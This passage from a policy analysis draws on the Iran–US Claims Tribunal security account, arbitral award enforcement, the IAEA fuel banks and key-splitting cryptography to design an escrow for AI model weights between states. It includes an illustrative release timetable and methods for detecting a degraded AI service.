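Iran received only part of the $8 billion. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986) describes how the Bank of England divided the money after Algeria's certificate. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans to Iran from groups of banks, and kept $1.418 billion for other bank debts. The rest, about $2.87 billion or 36% of the $7.955 billion named in the agreements, went to Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi.

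The Algerian central bank could order payment of a disputed debt from the money kept in London only when Bank Markazi and the American bank had certified an agreement, or when arbitrators had decided the amount. Once every debt was settled, the remaining money would go to Iran.

The agreements had no such rule for the money in New York. Repaying the loans cost less than expected, partly because Iran had already repaid some of the foreign banks, and with interest the unspent balance had grown to $485 million by March 1986. Iran wanted it back, while the United States said the two governments had to negotiate a new agreement first. A 1981 draft document would have moved any surplus into the London account, but Iran rejected it, apparently for other reasons. Iran filed its claim in October 1982. The tribunal ruled in August 1986 that the United States must return whatever the loans did not require,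 but left the amount to negotiation. Those talks failed, and in May 1987 the tribunal ordered the United States to transfer most of the money.

An AI escrow would have leftovers too, including superseded models, unspent fees and years of sealed logs. The provider will want the custodian to delete old weights, while the beneficiary may want to keep the last version known to work with its software. The agreement should set out what happens to each item, because these leftovers are unlikely to be worth four and a half years of litigation.

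### How the security account paid

The accords also created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. American companies and citizens had been suing Iran in American courts over broken contracts and seized property. The United States agreed to end those lawsuits and send the claims to the tribunal, and Iran agreed to fund an account to pay claimants who won.

Four banks signed the technical agreement for this account on 17 August 1981: the central banks of Algeria and Iran, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and N.V. Settlement Bank, which the Dutch central bank managed. The United States then transferred $2.038 billion that Iran had held in American banks. Settlement Bank put $1 billion into the security account and sent the rest to Iran. Iran had a strong incentive to help set up the account because it could not get the rest of the money until the account existed.

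The texts set out the following chain for an award against Iran:

1. The arbitrators issue the award and submit it to the tribunal's president.
2. The president notifies the escrow agent, the Algerian central bank.
3. The escrow agent instructs the depositary, Settlement Bank.
4. Settlement Bank pays the award from the account.
5. If the balance has fallen below $500 million, Settlement Bank notifies the other banks, and Iran must promptly refill the account to at least that level.

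In May 1983, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1983) recorded a $5.4 million settlement with four Esso companies as an award and ordered payment from the account. The arbitrators sent the award to the president "for notification to the Escrow Agent". The banks therefore did not have to interpret a private settlement or check that both sides had agreed to it. An AI custodian could ask for the same treatment. If the two states settle a cutoff claim by agreeing on six months of hosted access, the tribunal could record the terms as an award, and the custodian would carry it out like any other.

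The chain also separated deciding claims from paying them. Settlement Bank's only function was to carry out its duties under the agreements, and Iran did not have to approve each payment. The United States and the Netherlands made the money immune from seizure by creditors, and Settlement Bank could not invest it in the United States or Iran.

The technical agreement also protected the banks. As quoted in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), it did not bind the escrow agent or Settlement Bank to a tribunal decision that harmed their rights under the agreement. Anyone suing Settlement Bank had to do so in Amsterdam. An AI custodian will want similar terms, which should cover its fees and liability and state expressly that they do not affect its duty to release the weights.

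The account seems to have paid quickly. Iran told the tribunal that the account had paid every award "fully and immediately", and one of the Iranian judges wrote in 2000 that it had paid promptly. Neither gave a figure in days, and Iran had a reason to praise the account because it was arguing that a smaller balance was enough. But the United States complained in that case about the balance, not about late payment. By 5 November 1992 the original $1 billion had fallen to $253.6 million, so the account had paid out at least $746 million, plus everything Iran had added.

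### When Iran stopped refilling it

The balance had often fallen below $500 million, and for years Iran had topped it up, partly with interest from the account. The accords had not specified who should get that interest. In 1982 the tribunal ruled that it should go into a separate account, which Iran could use to top up the balance.

Several large awards caused the fall in November 1992. Settlement Bank notified the other banks the same day, but this time Iran did not restore the balance. The United States sent a letter in January 1993 and filed a claim, Case A/28, that September. In February 1996 the two governments agreed to put part of a $131.8 million settlement into the account. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded the settlement, which also covered a case before the International Court of Justice. Even after this deposit, the balance remained below $500 million.

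Iran mainly argued that the account existed to pay awards and already held enough to do so. It estimated that the two private claims still pending were worth no more than $62 million before interest. It also blamed low oil prices, its war with Iraq and hostile American acts for the low balance, and promised to add money if an award ever exceeded what the account held. The United States replied that Iran had agreed to keep a fixed minimum in the account until the last award was paid, and that the pending claims, including its own counterclaim against Iran, exceeded $500 million.

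On 19 December 2000, more than seven years after the United States filed its claim, the tribunal agreed that Iran had a duty to refill the account. It found the text clear and pointed out that the parties could have chosen a guarantee that shrank as claims were settled. It also saw no feasible way to verify Iran's argument that the balance was sufficient, because nobody could know how much the remaining claims would cost without deciding them first. A fixed minimum is easier to verify, since a bank statement shows whether the account meets it.

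An AI escrow needs an equally simple rule for updates. Each deposit should have a fixed deadline, so that the custodian only has to check whether it arrived on time. If the provider only has to keep a "reasonably current" model in escrow, the parties will argue about which improvements matter.

The tribunal held that Iran had been in breach since late 1992, but it refused to order Iran to refill the account because it could not assume that the breach, which had by then lasted eight years, would continue. The United States had also asked to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, and the tribunal refused that for the same reason.

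The second American request is worth writing into an AI agreement. If the provider misses a deposit, the beneficiary could pay its subscription fees to the custodian, who would hold them until the provider deposited the new model and it passed its tests. This would put pressure on the provider within a month, without anyone having to start a case. But the provider might respond by suspending the service for non-payment, so the agreement should treat payment to the custodian as payment to the provider.

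### Why weights are harder to hold than money

The Esso payment took about half of one per cent of the original $1 billion, and the rest stayed available for other claimants. The arbitrators could match each award to the claimant's loss. A tribunal that thought an AI cutoff was real but minor couldn't do the same with model weights, because part of a model's file is of little use and the whole file gives the beneficiary everything.

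A low balance also does less harm than an outdated model deposit. With $253.6 million left, the security account could still pay any smaller award in full, and every American winner was apparently paid even though the account went eight years without a refill. If no new model were deposited for eight years, the escrow would hold almost nothing worth releasing.

A mistaken payment is also easier to undo than a mistaken release of weights, because the recipient can return the same amount with interest. But depositing weights is less of a burden on the provider than depositing money. Iran could not spend the $1 billion while it was in the account, whereas a developer can keep selling access to a model after giving a copy to a custodian.

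Hosted access is more like money than the weights are, because a tribunal could order thirty days of it, limit it to certain hospitals or network defenders, extend it, or stop it. The security account's procedure would suit these orders well, since the panel's chair would notify the custodian of each order and neither state would have to approve it.

The account also secured only awards against Iran, which had to enforce its own awards against the United States through national courts. Iran argued that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation. The tribunal did not find the duty exceptional, because the United States had agreed in exchange to end its citizens' lawsuits against Iran and the court freezes on Iranian assets. An AI escrow would be just as one-sided, so the provider will want something in return, which could be a long purchase commitment or cheap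 electricity for the developer's data centres.

It also matters when the provider receives those benefits. In 1981 the United States urgently wanted its hostages back, and Iran, then at war with Iraq, wanted its money. Iran had received the main benefits more than a decade before it stopped refilling the account in 1992. That may not be why it stopped, but a provider that received its whole reward on signing would have little reason to deposit a new model five years later. The beneficiary should therefore pay in instalments, each due only after the custodian has tested a new deposit.

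In the hostage escrow, Algeria certified the hostages' departure, which its own diplomats had watched and both governments wanted, so it never had to rule on a disputed fact. A mediator could similarly certify a complete shutdown of an AI service, but if the provider called the shutdown a safety measure, the mediator would have to judge the provider's motives and would soon lose one side's trust. A mediator's certificate is therefore a suitable trigger for hosted access when anyone can observe the shutdown. The security account is a better model for releasing the weights, because its banks paid only after arbitrators had heard the claim or recorded a settlement.

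## Enforcing a ruling and the custodian's duty to obey it

A government that wins money from another government in arbitration often still has to find property the loser owns abroad and persuade a court to seize it. An escrow spares the beneficiary that search, because the custodian already holds the weights. But the beneficiary then depends on the custodian to hand them over, and the provider will give the custodian reasons not to. Under the safest rule, the custodian may check only a few facts about the ruling, and arbitrators decide every other objection.

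### How winners enforce rulings

More than 170 states belong to the New York Convention, and their courts must enforce foreign arbitral awards unless one of a few listed grounds for refusal applies. A court can refuse if the losing party shows, for instance, that it never agreed to arbitrate, that it had no chance to present its case, or that a court at the place of arbitration has set the award aside. A court can also refuse if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. Many members apply the convention only to commercial disputes, so a court might decide that it doesn't cover an award under a treaty between two governments. The two states could reduce that risk by putting the arbitration clause in a separate commercial contract, which might also let them use the ICC's emergency procedure.

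ICSID's members have accepted a stricter duty. Article 53 of the ICSID Convention makes an award binding and allows no challenge except through the convention's own procedures, such as annulment. Howard Kennedy's *The UK Supreme Court clarifies state immunity in ICSID award enforcement* explains that Article 54 requires every member to recognise the award and enforce its money obligations like a final judgment of its own courts. Even if ICSID could hear a case between two states, Article 54 would not help a beneficiary much, because it doesn't require courts to enforce an order to hand over a file. Article 55 preserves each country's rules on immunity from execution, which protect a state's property from seizure to satisfy a ruling.

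Enforcement of rulings between states depends mostly on the loser's promise to comply. If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the winner can go to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act, as Vidigal (2022) notes in *Remedies and Compliance*. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it that June. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can both veto Council resolutions.

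If the loser of a WTO dispute hasn't complied by its deadline and the two sides can't agree on compensation within 20 days, the winner can ask the WTO for permission to retaliate. Retaliation means suspending some of the winner's trade obligations towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs. It must match the harm from the breach and end when the loser complies. Vidigal finds that winners seldom use this permission and value it mainly as a threat.

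The threat of retaliation works best for large economies. An older count by VoxEU found 28 disputes in which the winner had asked to retaliate. In 20 of them, both sides were among the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada. A small country that taxed imports of American machinery would raise costs for its own factories and still not have the model.

In July 2022, a WTO arbitrator decided how Canada may calculate its retaliation if the United States imposes certain duties in future, according to the WTO's *Arbitration Reports*. An escrow agreement could likewise set in advance how much the beneficiary may deduct from its payments for each day of a cutoff.

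### Spain and Zimbabwe in London

Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court dismisses state immunity defence to registration of ICSID arbitration awards* (2026) distinguishes a court's power to decide a case against a state from its power to enforce the decision. A state can lose its immunity from the proceedings and still be immune from enforcement.

Investors held ICSID awards against Zimbabwe (from 2015) and Spain (from 2018) worth more than $226 million in total, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Says Spain, Zimbabwe, Waived Immunity From ICSID Awards* (Mealey's, 2026). The investors registered the awards with the High Court in London, a first step towards collecting the money, and both governments tried to have the registrations cancelled by claiming immunity. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims on 4 March in *The Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L.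 and another* (2026), because the two states had agreed, by joining the ICSID Convention, to let other members' courts recognise and enforce awards against them.

Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court confirms sovereign immunity is no defence to ICSID award* stresses that the waiver does not extend to execution. More than ten years after the award, Zimbabwe's creditors still had to find property that immunity didn't protect, which in Britain mostly means property a state uses for commercial purposes. Appeal courts in the United States, Australia and Singapore have also ruled on the question, according to One Essex Court's *Supreme Court judgment on sovereign immunity and ICSID awards*.

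Hill Dickinson also notes that a treaty waives immunity only if the state's consent is clear and unequivocal. Both states in an escrow agreement should therefore expressly waive immunity for the deposited weights at both stages. Only the parties to the agreement should be able to rely on the waiver. Otherwise, if the provider state owned the deposited copy, its unpaid creditors might try to seize it, as an American fund did with Argentina's navy ship in Ghana.

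### Making the custodian act

The provider's immunity matters much less in an escrow, but the custodian might ignore a ruling for release. If the custodian is a private company, the beneficiary could sue it in the host state, the country where the custodian keeps the weights. An international organisation would usually be immune from lawsuits by either the provider or the beneficiary. The agreement should therefore let the beneficiary start a quick arbitration against the custodian, limited to whether it has obeyed the ruling.

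Nuclear fuel provides the closest precedent for such a duty. In 2010 Russia agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the material for power-plant fuel, in reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. The reserve is for countries whose supply has stopped for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. Under the treaty, reprinted in UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), Russia "shall deliver" the uranium when the IAEA's Director General notifies it, must arrange the export licences, and has no right to investigate the disruption first.

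But Russia owns the uranium until delivery and stores it on its own territory. If Russia refused to deliver, the IAEA's only recourse under the treaty would be consultations. Either side can also end the agreement on a year's notice. An escrow improves on this by putting the weights outside the provider's control.

### Four degrees of deference

The agreement could tell the custodian to treat a ruling in one of four ways:

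1. Release on any certified ruling. A named official, for example at the PCA, certifies that a tribunal has ordered release, and the custodian checks only the certificate.
2. Check first. The custodian also confirms that the ruling is authentic, that it comes from a tribunal with jurisdiction, and that it is final.
3. Check first, with listed refusals. The custodian makes the same checks but may refuse because of fraud, nullity (a defect that makes the award void) or a defined security danger.
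4. Use its own judgment. The custodian decides for itself and treats any ruling as advice.

| Situation | Certified ruling | Check first | Listed refusals | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged ruling | Keeps the weights, unless the forger also faked the certificate | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them if it spots the forgery |
| Certified ruling from a tribunal the agreement doesn't name | Releases | Keeps them | Keeps them | Decides |
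| Award still open to review | Releases | Waits | Waits | Decides |
| Award won with false evidence | Releases | Releases | Refuses if it learns of the fraud | Decides |
| Valid award, but hackers are inside the beneficiary's data centre | Releases | Releases | Refuses until the danger ends | Decides |

The first rule is the fastest, and it gives the provider little reason to pressure the custodian, which has nothing to decide. The banks behind the Iran–United States security account worked in much the same way, but they were only paying out money. When a custodian holds model weights, one stolen signing key or one bribed official could permanently give a frontier model to someone with no right to it.

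Checking first would catch most forgeries and rulings from the wrong body, and might take a few hours. But "jurisdiction" and "finality" can be read too broadly. If the custodian may ask whether the tribunal was right to hear the case, it becomes a court of appeal. If it must wait until no court can overturn the award, it may wait for years. In July 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge only in October 2025. The custodian should instead check whether the agreement names this tribunal and whether the short review period in the agreement has ended.

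Listed grounds for refusal exist because some genuine awards should not be obeyed. In 2017 arbitrators ordered Nigeria to pay a company called P&ID $6.6 billion over a gas project that was never built. In October 2023 the High Court in London found that P&ID had obtained its awards by fraud, including by bribing a Nigerian official and giving false evidence. Nigeria had not yet paid, but a custodian facing a similar award under either of the first two rules would have released the weights years before the court found the fraud.

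The same case shows why a custodian shouldn't judge fraud itself. The High Court needed a trial lasting weeks, with witnesses and bank records. Losing providers would allege fraud or danger, and a nervous custodian would find it safer to believe them than to risk an irreversible mistake. If the states want these exceptions, the custodian should send the allegation to substitute arbitrators named in the agreement, since the original arbitrators may be among the accused. The substitutes could have ten days to rule, and the custodian should release the weights unless they uphold the allegation in that time.

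### The IAEA fuel bank

A custodian that uses its own judgment can act on the latest facts without waiting for a tribunal. The IAEA does this at its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which holds up to 60 cylinders of low-enriched uranium. The IAEA owns this uranium but not the reserve at Angarsk.

According to the IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the Bank*, the Director General decides whether a country's request for uranium from the agency's bank meets criteria set by the Board of Governors. "Exceptional circumstances" must have disrupted the uranium supply to a power plant, and the country must be unable to get uranium anywhere else. It must also have an inspection agreement with the IAEA and a clean record under it. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. No country is known to have drawn on the bank, so there is no known example of a Director General deciding a disputed request.

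Goldschmidt (2009), a former deputy head of the IAEA, made the best argument against this arrangement before the bank existed. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, he examined a draft under which the Director General would decide whether a disruption had technical or commercial causes. He called the Director General's ability to do so "questionable" because the IAEA doesn't know what the supply contracts say. Those contracts usually leave such questions to three arbitrators, who can take months or years to decide. He also doubted that the Director General could confirm that a country had been unable to buy fuel elsewhere.

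The present wording partly avoids the first problem, because "exceptional circumstances" doesn't require a finding about who broke a contract. But it is vaguer and gives the Director General more discretion. An AI custodian would also face the first problem, since it could easily see that a service had stopped but not why. The requirement to have no other source would be even worse in an AI agreement. As long as anyone can download a model like Kimi K3, a provider could argue that the beneficiary had an alternative.

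In *From Theory to Reality*, Harvey defends the fuel banks by arguing that a neutral official applies criteria everyone knows in advance. He concedes that governments the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran's, may not consider the agency neutral, but points out that a majority of its 35-member Board could reject a false accusation. This is only partly reassuring, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering any issue about its inspections, so a rival could block the country's access just by keeping an accusation on the agenda.

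The Board also consists of governments. When it approved the bank in 2010, John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, questioned the bank's usefulness. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said nobody had explained why a country refused fuel by other governments would ask the same governments for it through the IAEA. An AI custodian shouldn't have a board on which the provider and its allies can outvote everyone else. Even with a better board, the custodian should use its own judgment only for hosted access.

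### When rulings conflict or change

In September 2001, two tribunals ruled ten days apart on how the Czech Republic had treated the same television business. The London tribunal awarded the American investor Ronald Lauder no damages, while the Stockholm tribunal found the state liable to CME, a company he controlled. The Czech Republic eventually paid about $350 million. The state could comply with both rulings by paying once, but a custodian couldn't comply if one tribunal ordered it to release the weights and another ordered it to keep them.

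The two states should give one tribunal exclusive power over the weights and rank the rulings the custodian may receive. The tribunal's award would come first, then its interim orders, then the decisions of the panel or an emergency arbitrator. A ruling from any other body would not change the custodian's duties. If two rulings of equal rank conflict, the custodian should keep the weights, continue any hosted access and give the tribunal five days to decide which applies.

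A challenge that succeeds after release is harder to deal with. A British plan called the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, set out in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative of the* (2011), lets a supplier demand its uranium back if the recipient breaks its promises. A beneficiary that returns a model file may have kept a copy, so the provider would be left with weaker remedies: compensation, an end to future deposits, and an order to delete the weights, backed by inspections. Nearly all the review therefore has to happen before release. The agreement should also protect a custodian that obeyed an award that was valid at the time, because a custodian without that protection will look for reasons to wait.

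### When a court in the host state forbids release

A private custodian has to obey the courts of the country it operates in, and its staff could go to prison if they don't. The IAEA avoided this problem by treaty. In *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), Kazakhstan, the host state, promises that no court, official or law will interfere with the agency's property, and exempts it from export bans.

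An AI escrow needs the same promises but a much faster procedure. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan a list of the property at least 90 days before exporting it. Waiting that long to export a new model would use up about half the time before free public models caught up with it. If the IAEA and Kazakhstan disagree about the treaty, three arbitrators decide, but each of the last two appointments can take six months. The host should therefore approve the export of the weights when they arrive, and the states should name in advance the arbitrators for any dispute with the host.

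Kazakhstan's inspectors and emergency crews can also enter the store without the Director General's consent, though the operator must record each visit. The IAEA could detect the theft of a uranium cylinder by counting the rest, but the custodian couldn't detect copying of the weights this way, so it should store them only in encrypted form.

### When the provider says the weights won't be safe

Under the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, the supplier promises not to suspend the export licence unless its international obligations or its own published licensing standards require it. The licence also lapses temporarily whenever the Director General can't confirm that the recipient has a clean inspection record. Tying the lapse to a third party's confirmation is a good idea. The exception for published standards is riskier because a provider can publish new ones, so an escrow agreement should use the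 standards in force when the states sign it.

For AI, independent inspectors could test the beneficiary's data centre every year and issue a security certificate. If the provider alleged a danger, it could demand a new inspection within 14 days, but the existing certificate would remain valid in the meantime. If the data centre failed an inspection, the beneficiary would keep hosted access until it fixed the faults. The standard should be no stricter than the one the developer meets for its own copies, so that the provider can't demand impossible security measures.

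A certificate may not cover the main danger. Goldschmidt objected that a country could pass the fuel bank's test on declared material while the IAEA still had unanswered questions about undeclared material. Similarly, a beneficiary with a secure data centre could still move the weights elsewhere. Countries that want uranium from Angarsk must first promise to protect it and not re-export it without the IAEA's consent. The beneficiary should make similar promises when it joins the escrow, so that nobody has to negotiate them during a cutoff.

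### Splitting the key

A single court order or threat can stop a single custodian. To avoid this, the technical adviser could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among five custodians in different countries, so that any three of them can rebuild it. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, treats the key as a number *s* and hides it in a curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

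The adviser picks *a* and *b* at random and gives each of the five custodians one point on the curve, from *f*(1) to *f*(5). Three points determine the curve and therefore *f*(0), which is *s*. Any two points are consistent with every possible value of *s*, so two custodians together learn nothing about the key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.

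In general, if *n* custodians hold shares and *k* shares rebuild the key, *k* custodians can force release and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. The last two columns of the table assume that each custodian, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of giving up its share when it should keep it and a 10% chance of withholding it when it should release it.

| Shares needed | Custodians who can force release | Custodians who can block it | Chance of wrongful release | Chance of wrongful refusal |
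|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

Requiring four of five custodians to agree makes wrongful release very unlikely, but it lets the provider block a valid award by winning over only two of them. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, four of five does less expected harm than three of five only when a wrongful release is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The last row matches Forethought's plan for nine founding members. It does better than three of five on both measures, but it requires nine trustworthy custodians.

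The assumption that the custodians act independently matters more than the exact numbers. If all five rely on American banks or cloud companies, one threat of sanctions could stop them all. The two states also shouldn't hold shares. If each held one of the five, the beneficiary would always use its own share, so a wrongful release would need only two of the three neutral custodians to release theirs. The chance of a wrongful release would then rise from 0.9% to 2.8%.

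Splitting the key among five custodians leaves open how far they should defer to a ruling. If each judged the merits for itself, the five would in effect be a second tribunal, voting on a case already decided. They should instead all make the same few checks. The split then protects against a custodian that disobeys a ruling, but gives no custodian a say in the merits.

Hosted access weakens this protection, because the computers running the model need the decrypted weights. The custodians could release the key only to chips that certify which software they are running, but whoever controls the building might still find a way to copy the weights.

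Each of the five custodians should also keep a copy of the encrypted file, because if only one stores it, a court in that custodian's country can still block release. Giving the beneficiary a copy in advance would make release even faster, since only three short numbers would remain to be sent, but the beneficiary could then take its time trying to steal or buy those numbers.

Even a well-designed split can fail for ordinary reasons. In February 2020, a safe that wouldn't open forced ICANN to postpone a ceremony for using the key that secures the internet's domain-name system. The custodians should rehearse a release every year with a dummy key.

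## A worked procedure from complaint to release

Two states could combine existing procedures so that a beneficiary gets temporary use of the model five days after complaining, and the weights after seven to ten weeks. The illustrative timetable below draws on arbitration rules, court practice and escrow contracts, and no state has tried it. It assumes the states have already appointed a standing panel of two engineers and a lawyer, agreed on nine possible arbitrators, and had the custodian test a copy of each model.

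### The timetable

These are the steps for a complete shutdown:

| Day | Decision-maker | Question | Standard of proof | What the custodian does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Custodian | Did the beneficiary's authorised office sign the claim? | A valid signature | Freezes the deposit and secures the logs it holds |
| 1 | Panel's chair | Could evidence disappear? | An arguable claim | Keeps the logs and refuses to return the deposit |
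| 5 | Panel's chair | Does the claim look sound enough for temporary access? | More than 50% | Starts hosting the model with the developer's filters |
| 14 | Full panel | What happened technically, and does the claim still look sound? | More than 50% | Continues, limits or ends hosting |
| 45 | Three arbitrators | Did the trigger occur? | 90% for the weights, more than 50% for further hosting | Continues or ends hosting, and prepares any transfer |
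| 50–70 | Review committee, if the provider applies | Does the award have a serious defect? | The provider must prove a listed defect | Transfers the weights if the award survives |

The beneficiary sends its claim to the custodian, the panel, the PCA and the provider's designated office at the same time. The PCA draws three arbitrators by lot that day, so the tribunal can start work while the panel deals with temporary access. The developer has 48 hours to hand over any logs the custodian lacks.

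Before hearing the provider, the chair can order the developer to preserve its logs. The Singapore rules (SIAC, 2025) are a good model because the applicant must then send the other side everything it told the arbitrator, including at any hearing. Such an order lasts 14 days, so one made on day 1 would expire on day 15, just after the panel's determination. The panel could renew it.

The chair's day 5 deadline gives the provider three working days to answer a claim filed on a Saturday, if there is no public holiday. SCC Arbitration Institute's *Statistics 2025* suggests that this pace is realistic. The institute appointed all three emergency arbitrators requested that year within 12 hours, and they ruled an average of five days after receiving their cases. But Lowther and Hummelmose report that only 54% of decisions in 2019–2022 met the five-day limit. The agreement should therefore require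 the custodian to start hosting if the chair misses the deadline and independent probes have had no answer for 72 hours.

States that don't want to pay for a standing panel can instead opt in to the protocols on emergency interim measures and expedited procedure that the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) adopted in September 2024. The PCA supplies a model clause for opting in.

The award on day 45 is the least certain step. The parties in the sandeel case needed 84 days just to present their arguments. Cleary Gottlieb's *ICC Releases Revised Arbitration Rules, Effective June 1, 2026* questions whether even the three months allowed by the ICC's highly expedited procedure will work in practice. If the award is late, it should remain valid and hosting should continue. The Permanent Court of Arbitration rules let a tribunal issue separate awards at different times, so it could rule on further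 hosting first and on the weights later.

After the award, the provider has five days to ask for a review, and the committee has twenty days to decide. If the provider doesn't ask for one, the custodian can transfer the weights on day 50. If several custodians hold parts of the decryption key, they release their parts then.

A court could still interfere. In one case described by Lowther and Hummelmose, a Swiss bank thought a Russian company had met the conditions for payment under several guarantees, but the company's Swiss opponent got a Swiss court to forbid payment. An emergency arbitrator refused to make the opponent seek a pause in the court case. The main contracts provided for arbitration, but the guarantees put disputes before the Swiss courts. To avoid that split, the custodian's contract should contain the same arbitration clause as the agreement between the states.

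Too much detail in an arbitration clause can also cause problems. A Swedish lender's clause required its borrowers to pay all arbitration costs at the outset, whatever the result. The emergency arbitrator warned that the clause's many extra terms could make it invalid by constraining the tribunal, and ordered the borrowers to pay only their share of the advance. An escrow agreement should set the deadlines and the question to be decided, let the arbitrators decide how to run the hearing, and provide that the other terms stay in force if one is invalid.

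### How sure the decision-makers have to be

The standards in the timetable come from the threshold *R* / (*R* + *F*), where *R* is the harm from wrongly granting what the beneficiary wants and *F* is the harm from wrongly refusing it. The timetable assumes that the two harms are equal for hosted access and that wrongly transferring the weights is nine times as harmful as wrongly withholding them. These ratios are assumptions, and others give different thresholds:

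| *R* divided by *F* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4.5 | 82% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 18 | 95% |

If the ratio for hosting is half or double the assumed one, the threshold could be between 33% and 67%. The same uncertainty about the ratio for the weights gives a narrower range, from 82% to 95%. The states should therefore spend more of their negotiating time on the conditions for hosting, such as filters, usage limits and who may use the model, because these determine how much harm a mistake would do.

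Hosting also raises the standard for transferring the weights, because a beneficiary that can already use the model needs them less. Suppose that without hosting, a wrongful transfer would do three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, so the threshold is 75%. If continued hosting removes two thirds of the harm of a wrongful refusal, the ratio rises to nine and the threshold to 90%.

The tribunal should therefore answer two questions. Is the claim more likely than not to be sound? If so, is the tribunal at least 90% sure? If a claim passes only the first test, hosting would continue, for perhaps three months at a time, until the provider restores the service or new evidence settles the matter. Arbitrators rarely put numbers on their confidence, so the agreement should explain in words that the second test requires much stronger proof than an ordinary civil claim.

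### The June 2026 suspension

The American controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and service returned the day after they ended. The table shows when existing procedures would have produced a ruling if an ally had started them on 13 June. The UNCITRAL figures include the full seven days the two sides have to choose a decision-maker, but exclude any time the appointing authority needs.

| Procedure | Days | Ruling |
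|---|---|---|
| Stockholm emergency arbitrator | 6 | 19 June |
| UNCITRAL adjudication | 37 | 20 July |
| UNCITRAL highly expedited arbitration | 52 | 4 August |
| The same arbitration with the full extension | 97 | 18 September |
| Adjudication followed by compliance arbitration | 74 | 26 August |
| Adjudication and compliance arbitration with full extensions | 134 | 25 October |

Only the emergency arbitrator would have ruled in time. UNCITRAL's adjudication alone takes twice as long as the controls lasted.

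Under the illustrative timetable, the ally would have filed on Saturday 13 June and obtained an order preserving the logs on Sunday. Washington would have had until the end of Wednesday to answer, and the chair would have ruled on Thursday 18 June. If hosting had started automatically after 72 hours, the ally would have had the model sooner, on Monday evening, but before Washington's answer was due.

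The shutdown and its cause would have been easy to prove. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced both on the first evening. The chair would have had more trouble judging the security reason, because Anthropic said the flaws were minor and the government's letter gave no specific details. If the chair was 99% sure that an official measure had stopped the service and 60% sure that no legitimate reason justified it, the claim as a whole would have had a 59% chance of being sound. That is enough for hosting if wrongful hosting and wrongful refusal are equally harmful, but not if wrongful hosting is more than about one and a half times as harmful.

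The chair could have reduced the risk by having the custodian block the kind of request in the Amazon report. When Anthropic later restored Fable 5, it sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the custodian could have done the same if it held a copy of that model. But with these limits, access would have been little help to an ally that mainly wanted the model to find flaws in its own networks.

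By 27 June the panel could have tested whether other models found the same flaws. If they had, and the panel's confidence that Washington had no legitimate reason had risen to 85%, its confidence in the whole claim would have reached 84%. Hosting would have continued, but the custodian would have kept the weights. At 84%, a transfer makes sense only if a mistaken transfer would do less than about five times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

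Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The custodian could have ended hosting on about 4 July, once the probes had succeeded for 72 hours. The ally would have had the hosted model for the last thirteen days of the cutoff but would not have received the weights. If Washington had kept the controls in place, the award would have been due on 28 July and any transfer between 2 and 22 August.

This procedure assumes the custodian had a working copy of a model released only three days before the shutdown. The agreement should therefore require the developer to deposit each model, and the custodian to test it, before general sale.

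### A loss of quality over three months

Gradual deterioration is harder to prove. Suppose a developer, under quiet pressure from its government, starts sending some of a foreign health ministry's requests to its previous model. The current model answers 80% of the test questions correctly and the previous one 65%. Under the agreement, accuracy may fall by up to three percentage points. A monitor asks the service 200 new questions a day, or 6,000 a month, and compares its accuracy with a baseline measured on enough questions to treat as exact.

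| Month | Requests sent to the old model | Expected fall in the score | 95% margin of error | What the monitor can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5 points | ±1.0 | The service has probably got worse, but within the tolerance |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 points | ±1.1 | The fall is close to the limit |
| 3 | 30% | 4.5 points | ±1.1 | The fall exceeds the tolerance |

Cheaper tests could detect a change to the model earlier. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that searches for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter how often each word appears. The method performed about as well as tests that need more than the model's text, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that where a service reports the probabilities of individual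 words, a monitor can detect even a single step of further training.

None of these tests can show who ordered a change, so after an alarm in the first month, the developer should have seven days to explain what it changed.

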